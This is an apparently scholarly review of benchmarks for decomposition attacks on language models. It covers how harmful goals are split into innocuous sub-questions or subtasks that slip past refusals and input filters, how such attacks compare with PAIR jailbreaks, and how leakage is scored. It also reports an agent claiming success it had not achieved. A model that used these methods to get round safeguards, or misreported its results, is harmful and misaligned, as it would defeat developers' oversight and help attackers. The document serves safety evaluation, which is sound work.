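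According to the appendix, the researchers did two training runs, each with the facts for a different set of instructions, and tested both on the first set. The gap would then compare the same instructions with and without supporting facts, which is the comparison needed for the argument. The appendix's version is probably accurate, since it would explain why the gap exists and grows with width.

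Even on that reading, lower surprise doesn't show that a model can assemble an answer. The facts keep the names and numbers from the original instructions. If a model has seen the name of a rare flower in a list of facts, it will assign that name a higher probability in a recipe, which lowers surprise whether or not the model can combine the facts.

The score is also a poor measure of absolute risk. The paper points out that the probability of producing some forbidden output is at least the probability of producing any particular member of the forbidden set. If L is the total loss on that member, the risk is at least e^(−L). But the paper reports loss per token. At an illustrative 3 nats per token, a 100-token instruction has a total loss of 300 nats, so the lower bound is e^(−300), which is effectively zero. The scores are useful for comparing one width with another, which is how the paper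 uses them.

The design does offer an indisputable ground truth, because the target is an existing text, the experimenter knows what went into the training data, and anyone can publish the whole set. An outside tester can't do the same with a commercial model, because only the developer controls the training data. But a developer could plant the ingredients of an invented secret such as Bluewick in its own training text and later run a full decomposition attack to recover the recipe.

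### Checking the state of a software environment

DecompBench, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced in June 2026, has the clearest end-states of any benchmark discussed here. Its 253 tasks take place in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. The harmful result is a change in those systems that a program can check for.

The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, in eight categories that include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each template gives a harmful goal and a graph of the steps that lead to it, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. Software then filled each step with a suitable action from a catalogue of 335, such as querying a database or posting a message. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected implausible combinations. For each of the rest, GPT-4o wrote a task description that states only the final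 objective. It also wrote *checkpoints*, yes-or-no conditions that hold if the attack has succeeded. The researchers checked every task by hand.

In a Bluewick version, the goal might be to change the sugar figure in the maker's recipe database and disguise the change as routine maintenance. The three checkpoints would be whether the figure has changed, whether the log has a new entry, and whether that entry would pass for genuine. A simple rule can check the first two, but the third needs a judge.

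There are about 1,030 checkpoints, or four per task. Rules alone decide 74.9% of them. For another 13.3%, a program extracts a document or message and GPT-4o judges its content. For the remaining 11.8%, GPT-4o judges the record of the agent's actions. One of the researchers labelled a random sample of 150 judged checkpoints and agreed with GPT-4o on 137 of them (91.33%). A second, independent labeller would have made that figure more reliable. Still, there is only about one judged checkpoint per task, so errors at this rate would change at most around 9% of the verdicts on whole tasks.

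Each agent received every task both as a single request and as a series of subtasks, each in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o had split the tasks into six subtasks on average. Only the changes already made to the company's systems carried over between subtasks. A task counted as a full success if every checkpoint passed.

| Agent | Full success, whole task | Full success, split task | Checkpoints passed, whole | Checkpoints passed, split |
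|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 68.3% | 12.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 11.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 64.4% | 9.8% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8% | 53.0% | 14.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 48.2% | 6.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 42.7% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% | 39.2% | 64.5% |

For six of the seven agents, full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Errors by the judge could not produce a rise of that size. (The figures for GPT-5-mini, Haiku and Qwen are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each.)

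Checking the final state also guards against an agent's mistaken reports. In one GPT-5-mini run, the agent had to get a piece of information from each of three simulated employees in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, so nothing it did afterwards had the intended effect, yet it reported success throughout. The evaluator found none of the required changes and recorded a failure, but a grader who relied on the agent's messages might have recorded a success.

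Full success is a strict standard, however, and it misses partial harm, such as when an intruder falsifies half of a company's records before failing. The researchers examined 198 split tasks that GPT-5-mini failed because of an error rather than a refusal. In 57% of them, the first error came in the last third of the subtasks, after the agent had completed most of the sequence.

The share of checkpoints passed captures some of this partial harm, but it is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 refused 244 of the 253 tasks and still passed 13.7% of the checkpoints. If the nine tasks it attempted had a typical number of checkpoints, they held only about 4% of the total, so most of the passes came from tasks it refused. Some checkpoints may test conditions that already hold before the agent does anything. A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed no tasks and passed 5.9% of the checkpoints,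 which suggests that such conditions can't account for all of Opus 5's passes. Opus 5 probably carried out parts of some tasks before it refused. Running the checks on an agent that does nothing would show how many checkpoints pass from the start.

### Why the method stops at knowledge

In DecompBench, the environment replaces the composer by combining the results of the subtasks. Each subtask changes the environment, and the harm consists of those changes taken together, which a program can read. The researchers can let the attack finish because they reset the whole system before the next task. A database in the test environment is a real database, so the program can detect the harmful act itself, although the company is fictional.

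An adversary who gathers knowledge leaves no comparable result to inspect. A program can check whether someone has copied the Bluewick recipe file to an outside folder. But a tester would have to question a rival who asked about flowers, foam and sugar to find out whether the rival now knows what the file contains. The tester would then have to compare the replies with a key, which brings back all the difficulties of keys and rubrics. Whether the knowledge is sufficient also depends on who holds it, while a changed database entry is the same whoever changed it. Nor can a tester safely follow dangerous instructions to see whether they work, because a laboratory can't be reset afterwards. If the instructions worked, the tester would have produced the thing the benchmark exists to prevent.

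Even in DecompBench, rules are not enough when the harm depends on what a reader would believe. One task required the agent to add false records that blended in with the existing ones. The agent copied identification numbers from neighbouring records into the new ones, and the duplicates made the forgery detectable. A rule that checked only for new records would have passed this attempt, so the quality check was needed to catch the flaw.

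Testers could most easily move from checking answers to checking results in cybersecurity. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 grade scripts for breaking into computers, but a tester could run at least some of those scripts against a dummy machine. BSD's 15 cybersecurity questions are multiple-choice, like its biology questions, but some of them could probably become tasks with an end-state that a tester can check. The biology questions could not, so for them the benchmark has to rely on an answer key that nobody can test by experiment.

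## The simulated adversary

In a benchmark, the simulated adversary produces the answers that are marked against the answer key, so its own errors affect the measurement. An unskilled adversary can make a target model look safe even when the model leaks hazardous knowledge.

### One question through the pipeline

Brown and colleagues write the attack on a task X as three operations. The decomposer splits the task into subquestions, {X₁, …, Xₙ} = D(X). The target model answers each one separately, Yᵢ = T(Xᵢ). The composer then produces the final answer, Y = C({Y₁, …, Yₙ}). The composer also sees the original question.

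Suppose the question is which treatment keeps Bluewick's dye from fading during its year on the shelf, and the options are vinegar, rosemary extract, a second boiling and extra sugar. In this invented case the answer is rosemary extract, because air fades the dye and the extract slows the fading. The decomposer might ask what makes flower dyes fade, what acid does to blue ones, and which plant extracts cooks use to protect food from air.

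The adversary can fail to reach the right answer at any step. The decomposer may leave out the question about extracts because it lacks the information that air matters, so the adversary never gets the fact it needs. The target model may refuse a question or answer it wrongly, for instance by claiming that rosemary speeds up fading, and a composer without information about dyes will accept the error. Even if all three replies are right, the composer may choose vinegar because it fails to connect the reply about acid with the fact that Bluewick is blue in the bottle.

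Only one of these four losses, refusal, comes from the target model's safeguards, but the score doesn't separate them. If the adversary avoids each loss 80% of the time, independently of the others, it works out the answer only 41% of the time, compared with 80% if refusals were the only loss.

Glukhov and colleagues use a slightly different pipeline, in which the adversary asks its questions in rounds and can base later questions on earlier replies. For example, an adversary that learned in the first round that air fades the dye could ask about extracts in the second. Their adversary also keeps only the relevant part of each reply, which adds another step where a fact can be lost.

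*Hidden in Plain Sight* gives some evidence on which losses matter most. Its agents seldom refused split tasks, and errors in doing the work accounted for 67.9% to 97.2% of failures, depending on the agent.

Brown and colleagues tested more directly how much refusals hinder the adversary, using their easier set of 126 questions and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Adding a jailbreak that got every sub-question answered raised the misuse rate only from 84% to 87%. Refusals would presumably hinder the adversary more on a target with stronger safety training.

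### Ignorant without being clumsy

The simulated adversary represents someone who doesn't know the answer, so neither the decomposer nor the composer may contain it. If the composer already contains the fact that rosemary extract protects the dye, it will choose the right option whatever the target model outputs. A decomposer that contains this fact can leak it more subtly, by generating a question such as whether rosemary extract keeps flower dyes from fading. The composer can then infer the answer from the question, and the benchmark would attribute the adversary's own information to the target model.

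This is why Brown and colleagues use the same weak model at both ends, usually Qwen2.5-7B, which does little better than guessing on their questions. But a small model lacks skill as well as knowledge. A real adversary might know nothing about dyes and still be good at working out what to ask. Qwen's poor planning lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the target model.

*Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, avoids clumsy splitting by having an expert divide the harmful objective into parts that together make up the whole. This is a reasonable way to generate attacks for a detector to find, but it would be a misleading way to measure what the target model contributes, because knowing how the parts fit together is a good share of the knowledge that an ignorant adversary lacks.

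Brown and colleagues tried to teach the adversary to decompose questions without teaching it biology. They had o3-mini split 700 harmless general-knowledge questions into 3, 6 or 12 parts each, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. The choice of o3-mini is a little awkward because it answers 77.7% of BSD's biology questions correctly when asked directly, and it might have passed some of that knowledge to Qwen. One of BSD's two controls checks for this.

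### Fixing the number of questions

An adversary with no limit on its questions could ask about every edible flower in turn until it came to Bluewick's, so its score would mostly measure how long it kept asking. A fixed limit also keeps comparisons fair, so Brown and colleagues allowed every attack method twelve calls to the target model per task. The attacks in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments typically took six.

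Glukhov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to state the number of questions alongside any claim about leakage. They prove that if a defence limits the expected leakage from any single question to ε, then k questions fixed in advance can leak at most kε in expectation, plus a term for dependence between the replies. That term is zero if the replies are independent given the adversary's prior belief. So to keep the same guarantee when users ask twice as many questions, a developer has to halve ε.

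Counting questions is still a crude way to set a budget. Twelve questions are plenty for a multiple-choice item, since they allow three about each of the four options, but may be too few for an open-ended one. The length of the replies matters too. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* asks each target model for one to three sentences per question, so the composer has at most about fifteen sentences to work with. In *Magnet*, each part of the attack continues until it yields a finished product. A success rate obtained that way wouldn't be comparable with one from BSD.

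### How many sub-questions get an answer

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the sub-questions in Brown and colleagues' tests, though it answered only 3% of the original questions. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the sub-questions and about 1% of the originals. (The 3% and 1% match the shares that the models answered correctly when asked directly, so the shares they answered at all may be slightly higher.)

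These models still refused more than half of the sub-questions, yet the adversary did surprisingly well. If it had needed replies to all of three sub-questions for each question, and Claude had answered each sub-question independently with a probability of 42%, it would have had the full set only 7% of the time. Guessing on the remaining questions would have raised its score to about 31%, or less if it had needed more sub-questions answered. Its actual score was 41.6%. Either an incomplete set of replies is often enough, or the refusals cluster on certain questions and leave others fully answered. Brown and colleagues report that the attack's success correlates strongly with the share of sub-questions answered, but that doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

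The rate of compliance depends on the adversary and its questions as much as on the target model. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, eight target models each received 3,000 sub-questions, and about 90% of the replies contained no refusal at all. GPT-5.2 refused outright only 1.8% of the time. GPT-5 refused far more often in BSD, but the later model may not be any laxer, because the two benchmarks use different decomposers and cover different subjects. Many of the 600 goals in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* are everyday offences such as insurance fraud, whereas BSD's main set is entirely about dangerous biology.

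GPT-5.2 partially refused another 19.2% of the sub-questions, the highest share of the eight models. Unlike an outright refusal, which leaves the composer with almost nothing, a partial refusal can still contain a usable fact. If the target model declines to discuss preserving Bluewick but adds that rosemary extract protects most flower dyes, the adversary has what it needs. DeepSeek-Chat had the opposite pattern, with 11.1% outright refusals and 5.0% partial ones, and judges rated the answers assembled from its replies as less useful for harm. A benchmark that counts both kinds of refusal together will overrate the safety of a model like GPT-5.2.

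### Where BSD's score comes from

If the adversary's gain comes from the target model's replies, more replies should increase it. Brown and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the target, and found that accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions. This may be partly because extra questions make up for refusals. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of compliance, the chance of getting at least one reply is 80% with three sub-questions and over 99% with twelve, again assuming that refusals are independent.

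*Hidden in Plain Sight* found no consistent relation between the number of subtasks and success. This is weak evidence against the pattern in BSD, because the paper compared different tasks that needed different numbers of steps, and only one task had three steps and only one had nine. Subtasks also differ from BSD's sub-questions. An extra sub-question is another chance to learn something useful, while an extra subtask is often another step the agent must get right.

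The adversary's accuracy might rise with more sub-questions because of the extra computation rather than the target model's knowledge, since models often do better on a hard problem when they work through it in pieces. The first control tests this explanation with WMDP questions, which the target model answers freely. The split attack did worse on them than asking directly, whereas it should have helped if splitting were a better way to solve problems in general.

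That rules out a large general benefit from splitting, but not a small one. The weak model chooses the final option in the split attack, whereas the strong target model chooses it when asked directly, and this handicap could hide a small gain from splitting. On BSD's own questions, o3-mini, which seldom refuses them, scored 77.7% when asked directly and 82.0% under the split attack. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it isn't in the same direction as the WMDP result.

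The second control removes the strong model. Qwen2.5-7B answers the sub-questions instead, and either the ordinary or the trained version of Qwen writes them.

| Who writes the sub-questions | 3 sub-questions | 6 sub-questions | 9 sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 29.2% | 33.2% |
| Trained decomposer | 29.6% | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The two rows never differ by more than 2 points, which is less than the sampling error for fifty questions run five times each. So the training did not give the decomposer knowledge it could pass on through its questions. If the decomposer had learned o3-mini's knowledge of biology along with its way of splitting problems, the composer should have done better even without a strong model to consult.

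The table also helps with the doubt left by the first control. With splitting but no strong model, the weak model scores about 30%, compared with 41.6% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers the sub-questions and 45.3% when GPT-5 does. Scores rise slightly between three and nine sub-questions, at least for the ordinary decomposer, but a rise that small could be noise. Most of the gain over guessing seems to come from the target model's replies, though splitting may add a few points.

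### Why a low score does not show safety

The seven target models in the next table were tested twice on the same biology questions, with a different adversary each time. The second adversary had the trained decomposer and asked more sub-questions, so the table can't show which change mattered more.

| Target model | Ordinary adversary | Improved adversary | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 46.0% | +4.4 |
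| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 65.6% | +12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 74.0% | +5.6 |
| o3-mini | 82.0% | 81.2% | −0.8 |
| o3 | 52.0% | 68.8% | +16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 82.0% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 50.6% | +5.3 |

The target models were the same in both columns. A tester who had only the first column would have put o3's misuse rate at 52%, about 17 points below the rate a modestly better adversary achieved. That tester would also have thought o3 much safer than GPT-4o, when most of the apparent difference came from the adversary's lack of skill. The training that improved the adversary took 40 minutes on eight graphics processors.

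A misuse rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible adversary could achieve with the same budget, since that adversary could always ask the questions that the simulated one asked. How much better it could do is usually unknown. A high score shows that the target model can be misused on these questions, but a low score may only mean that the decomposer was weak.

Glukhov and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definition of safety. A defence meets their standard only if expected leakage stays below a set limit for every adversary in a given collection, whatever that adversary's prior beliefs, and for every possible set of k questions. A benchmark tests one adversary and the few sets of questions that adversary writes. No number of such trials can prove that a defence meets the standard, though a single trial can prove that it doesn't.

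The bound holds for the true misuse rate, and a score from fifty questions can exceed that rate by luck. It also applies only to the task as set, so a score on BSD's multiple-choice questions isn't a lower bound for someone who has no answer options to choose from.

The bound applies to uplift only if the adversary's knowledge also stays fixed. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with larger open models, the misuse rate on GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to between 71% and 78%, but one of those models gained no uplift. An adversary that knows more can have a higher misuse rate while gaining less from the target model.

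A tester can get some idea of how loose the bound is by removing the target model's refusals and asking it the original questions directly. Brown and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, and the version without refusals scored higher than any attack on the guarded one. That score is a rough upper limit on an attack's score, since an ignorant adversary can hardly extract more knowledge than the target model contains. For a closed commercial model, usually only the developer has such a version to test.

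## Scoring the assembled answer

After the composer gives its final answer, the tester scores it against the ground truth. For multiple-choice questions, the score can be the number of right answers or a measure of how far the adversary's beliefs have moved. A program can't grade free text with an answer key, so testers usually have other language models judge it.

### Counting right answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions the adversary gets right, which is what BSD's misuse rates measure. Anyone with the answer key and the adversary's choices can reproduce it.

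Accuracy doesn't measure confidence. Suppose a question asks what keeps Bluewick's dye from fading, and the options are vinegar, rosemary extract, a second boiling and extra sugar. The correct answer is rosemary extract. An adversary that gives it a probability of 28% and each of the others 24% scores the same point as one that gives it 97%. An adversary that raises its probability for rosemary extract from 2% to 45% gains no points if it still gives vinegar 50%, even though it has nearly ruled out the other two options and could find the answer with two test bottles.

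Lucky guesses also raise the score. If an adversary knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On this assumption, Brown and colleagues' adversary, which scored 45.3% with GPT-5 as the target, knew about 27% of the answers. Learning another 40% of the answers would raise its expected accuracy by only 30 points, because it would already have guessed about a quarter of them correctly.

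Guessing can also distort the comparison between attacks. The best jailbreak of GPT-5 scored 18.7%, below what blind guessing would score, so a refusal evidently counts as a wrong answer. The composer in a decomposition attack always picks an option, so it gets some questions right by luck, while a jailbreak that meets a refusal has no such chance. If all the jailbreak's failures were refusals and the adversary guessed on each of them, the jailbreak would score about 39%, and the decomposition attack's lead would shrink from 27 points to 6. Some of the failures were presumably wrong answers, so the true correction is smaller, but a tester could easily avoid the problem by letting every adversary guess.

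### Measuring a change of belief

When the answer options are fixed, a tester can also measure the adversary's confidence directly, because a language model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one. Glukhov and colleagues record the probability of the correct option before the attack (p₀) and after it (p₁).

An obvious way to compare the two is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(p₁/p₀), which measures in nats how much less the right answer would surprise the adversary. But the logarithm depends only on the ratio. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold and both come to 2.20 nats, although an adversary that gives the right answer a probability of 0.009 will almost certainly act on a wrong one. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final belief to get their score, impermissible information leakage (IIL):

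IIL = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀)

| Belief before | Belief after | ln(p₁/p₀) | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.50 | 4.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −0.22 |

An adversary with no idea which of the four treatments protects the dye starts by giving the correct one a probability of 0.25. If the target model's replies raise that probability to 0.85, the leakage is 1.04 nats. As intended, the weighting makes the leakage for the rise from 0.001 to 0.009 almost zero.

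The starting belief still has a very large effect on the score. Three of the adversaries in the table finish at 0.9 and are equally able to make the cordial, but their scores range from 0.36 to 4.05. The adversary that was most confidently wrong at the start scores highest. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how much the adversary learned, but a few questions on which the weak model starts out confidently wrong can dominate an average.

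### Swings that look like leakage

The formula also gives more weight to gains than to losses. Suppose the adversary's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on one question and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on another. It gets one of the two questions right both before and after the attack, so its accuracy is unchanged. Yet the mean IIL is (1.98 − 0.22)/2, or about 0.88 nats, which looks like a serious leak.

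The two logarithms are equal and opposite, but the gain has a weight of 0.9 and the loss a weight of 0.1. No question can contribute less than −0.37 nats, while the possible gain has no upper limit. Being thoroughly misled barely lowers the score. An adversary whose probability for the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.001 loses less than 0.01 nats, whereas one whose probability falls only to 0.33 loses 0.33 nats.

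Random swings in belief therefore raise the mean IIL. If a belief starts at 0.5 and the attack moves it to 0.9 in half of the runs and to 0.1 in the other half, the average belief is still 0.5, but the mean IIL is 0.18. This matters because the adversary is a small language model, and several paragraphs of loosely relevant text in its prompt may well shift its probabilities even if they contain nothing useful.

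The asymmetry has some merit, because a company whose model has leaked one recipe gains little from having confused the same rival about another. But it also means that a reader can't interpret mean IIL as a net gain in knowledge. A simple check would be to give the composer replies to unrelated questions and treat the resulting IIL as the noise level. Reporting accuracy alongside IIL would also help.

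### Decomposition against a jailbreak

Glukhov and colleagues used IIL to compare a decomposition attack with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which an adversary model repeatedly rewrites a request until a judge model rates the reply a success. They adapted PAIR so that the adversary then uses what it has obtained to answer the multiple-choice question, which gives both attacks the same kind of score.

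In their October 2024 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues ran the comparison on the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. The target model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the filter combined Llama Guard with a smaller model that checked the input for jailbreaks. They tested two small models as the adversary: Mistral 7B, which has no safety training, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has some. The decomposition attack used two rounds of three sub-questions and was run five times per question. The researchers skipped any question on which the adversary already gave one option a probability close to 1, which removed some of the confidently wrong answers that would have produced enormous scores.

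The table gives the mean IIL with its standard error, the p-value for the difference between the attacks, and the average number of times an attack triggered the filters.

| Adversary and subject | IIL, decomposition | IIL, PAIR | p-value | Flags, decomposition | Flags, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
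| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The largest difference in leakage is Mistral's in biology, but it is the least certain of the three that count as significant. A cautious correction for making four comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0125, which only the two Llama results meet.

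It is hard to say what 0.95 means in practice because different changes can produce it. Assuming the logarithm is the natural one, a score of about 0.95 could come from every question rising from 0.25 to about 0.81, or from half of the questions rising from 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest not changing. The gap between 0.95 and 0.59 also doesn't show that Mistral is the better attacker. Glukhov and colleagues warn that adversary models are difficult to compare because they start from different beliefs.

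Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because it needs a single prompt that both gets past the filters and draws a clear answer to a forbidden question, and these aims conflict. A decomposition attack can gain a little information from every reply, but it gains nothing when a question can't be split into parts. For example, a rival who needs the weight of sugar in a bottle of Bluewick can only ask for it directly. The researchers found more of these purely factual questions in chemistry, and think they may partly explain the lower scores there.

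The version that Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 is much larger. It has 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, four target models and three adversaries, and decomposition again leaked more on average. It also reports a second score, the share of initially wrong answers that became right. This score counts only changed answers, not greater confidence in the same answer, but it leaves out right answers that became wrong. An adversary that first gets 40 of 100 questions right and then guesses on all of them could correct 15 of its 60 wrong answers, a "success rate" of 25%, while its accuracy falls from 40% to 25%. Uplift in accuracy counts the losses as well.

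One result from the larger experiment, for a copy of Llama 3.1 70B that had gone through unlearning, is hard to interpret. Unlearning cut the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 81.9% to 44.2%, yet the decomposition attack kept its performance against it. Unlearning may have removed the specific answers but left the general facts needed to answer the sub-questions. But the attack's performance could also reflect noise in the adversary's beliefs, which would persist even if the target had lost the knowledge, and neither of the two scores can rule this out.

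### Choosing the better of two texts

IIL requires a short list of possible answers, but nobody can list every recipe a composer might write. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* therefore compares whole texts for each of its 600 harmful goals.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* uses a single model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B without refusals, as both decomposer and composer throughout. It sends the same sub-questions to eight target models: three sizes of Qwen3, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2. The composer receives the goal and one target model's replies, with instructions to add no knowledge of its own and to say so if the replies are insufficient. Differences between the final texts should therefore come mostly from the replies.

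Each judge model picks the text that gives more practical help, or declares a tie. A target model wins a goal if at least three of the four judges prefer its text. A model's win rate is the share of goals it wins, excluding goals where neither text gets three votes.

Within both families, the judges tended to find the composer's answer more useful when a larger model had answered the sub-questions. Willingness to answer can't be the reason, because the smallest model in each family refused least. Qwen3-0.6B answered 98.6% of the sub-questions without any refusal, compared with 94.7% for Qwen3-32B, and Gemma3-1B answered 94.6%, compared with 85.9% for Gemma3-27B.

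Refusals seem to matter more in comparisons between model families. DeepSeek-Chat often refused outright and did comparatively badly, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused only in part and remained competitive.

Dropping the undecided goals can make a win rate look more decisive than it is. In the comparison of Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B, the judges reached a majority on 72.7% of the goals, or about 436 of 600. If the larger model had won 300 of those, its win rate would be 69% with the undecided goals dropped, but only 50% with them included.

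### How far the judges agree

The paper reports how often the judges reach a majority, which it calls coverage, and how often all four choose the same model. It also gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The table shows four of the pairs and adds a calculation for judges who decide by coin toss and never declare a tie.

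| Pair of target models | Coverage | All four agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 75.2% | 0.146 |
| Gemma3-27B and GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 63.0% | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 20.5% | 0.066 |
| Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B | 72.7% | 38.7% | 0.341 |
| Coin tosses | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0 |

Four fair coins land with at least three on the same side 62.5% of the time, so a coverage of 73% or 81% is much less impressive than it sounds.

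Kappa can also be misleadingly low. The judges nearly always preferred Qwen3-32B's texts to Qwen3-0.6B's, and when almost every verdict is the same, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. Kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, so the low value of 0.146 is no reason to doubt that the larger model's texts looked better.

The kappa of 0.066 for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 is more worrying. The judges split three to one on 362 of the 600 goals. If all four had the same leanings and voted independently, we would expect such splits on at most half of the goals, but they occurred on 60%. One judge probably tended to favour a different model from the other three. If so, the winner of a close contest depends on which judges the researchers chose, since replacing one judge in the majority could turn a three-to-one vote into a tie. The paper treats the low kappa as a sign of uncertainty about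 the panel and doesn't claim a definitive ranking for this pair.

A panel also can't correct a bias that its members share. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that judge models favour longer texts, texts in a particular position, and texts they wrote themselves. Favouring their own texts is less of a concern here, because the same composer wrote every text. Length could matter, because longer answers from a target model give the composer more to include. The judges had instructions to ignore verbosity, but this is a weak safeguard. Showing each pair twice, in both orders, would at least reveal a preference for whichever text comes first.

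### From relative to absolute scores

Even a unanimous vote by the judges would not show that the winning text is dangerous. Suppose one recipe for Bluewick names the wrong flower and the wrong extract, and another names the wrong flower but the right extract. The second would win every comparison, but neither would make the cordial. One target model could win 90% of comparisons when both models are harmless, or when both reveal the whole recipe and one presents it more neatly. The judges also scored the margin of victory from 0 to 3, but the win rate doesn't use those scores.

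An appendix to *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* therefore scores each text by itself, with a formula from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge model decides whether the text is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

S = (1 − r)(c + s − 2)/8

A refusal scores 0, and a text with top marks for both qualities scores 1.

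| Target model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.845 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.940 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.945 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.955 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.960 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.980 |

The order within each family matches the pairwise results, but between 68.7% and 90.0% of the texts, depending on the judge, received the maximum score. The paper keeps pairwise comparison as its main measure partly for this reason. It describes the absolute scores as ratings of usefulness, not estimates of real-world harm.

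The figure for Qwen3-0.6B is the most revealing because the model is tiny, presumably gets many technical facts wrong, and had at most three sentences for each answer. It is hard to believe that texts assembled from its replies come 85% of the way to a working plan for bioterrorism or insurance fraud. The formula rewards a text for being convincing and specific, and a text can be both without being correct. A recipe for Bluewick with exact weights and the wrong flower could earn 5 for both qualities and score 1, while a correct recipe that is tentative about the quantities might earn 3 and 4 and score 0.625.

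### Fluent answers that are wrong

Researchers had already met this problem with jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues found that existing scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. Jailbroken models often complied but gave poor answers, because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to reduce a model's abilities as well.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured that loss without judging anything hazardous. They took questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and WMDP biology, and instructed or trained models to refuse them. They also reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse them. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they produced a version about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model still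 solved in that form. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the models' answers with the known ones.

The "tax" is the proportion of its original accuracy that a model loses under a jailbreak. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly before it is trained to refuse, and 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak are right, the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals on mathematics, but some had a tax of up to 92% while others had almost none. A score based on compliance would have rated them about equally.

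PAIR was among the methods that degraded replies the most. Some of its disadvantage in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from poorer replies, as well as from the conflict they describe between passing the filters and getting a clear answer. However, the 92% loss was in mathematical reasoning, and recall of biological facts may suffer less.

A decomposition attack avoids this tax in principle, because the target model answers ordinary questions as it normally would. Errors can still arise when the target model is wrong or the composer combines its answers badly. A fluent composer can hide both kinds of error from a judge that doesn't know the subject. Nikolić and colleagues point out that it is circular to ask a language model to assess hazardous instructions when nobody has established that it has the expertise.

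*FUSE* is one of the few studies to compare a judge model with specialists on hazardous material. It tests twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, and three experts in the field rated some of the same material as the judge. The experts agreed closely with one another. For how usable the harmful answers were, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts' and were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. For how well a model resisted pressure to misbehave, the correlation was 0.78 and the judge's ratings were 23.8 points higher. The judge therefore overrated both the danger of the answers and the strength of the defences, so correcting for a generally alarmist or complacent judge would not fix both errors. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

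Even the judge's ranking of answers is rough. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.63 means that the judge and the experts would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random errors of that size would average out over 600 goals, but errors from a consistent bias, such as preferring the more polished of two wrong answers, would not.

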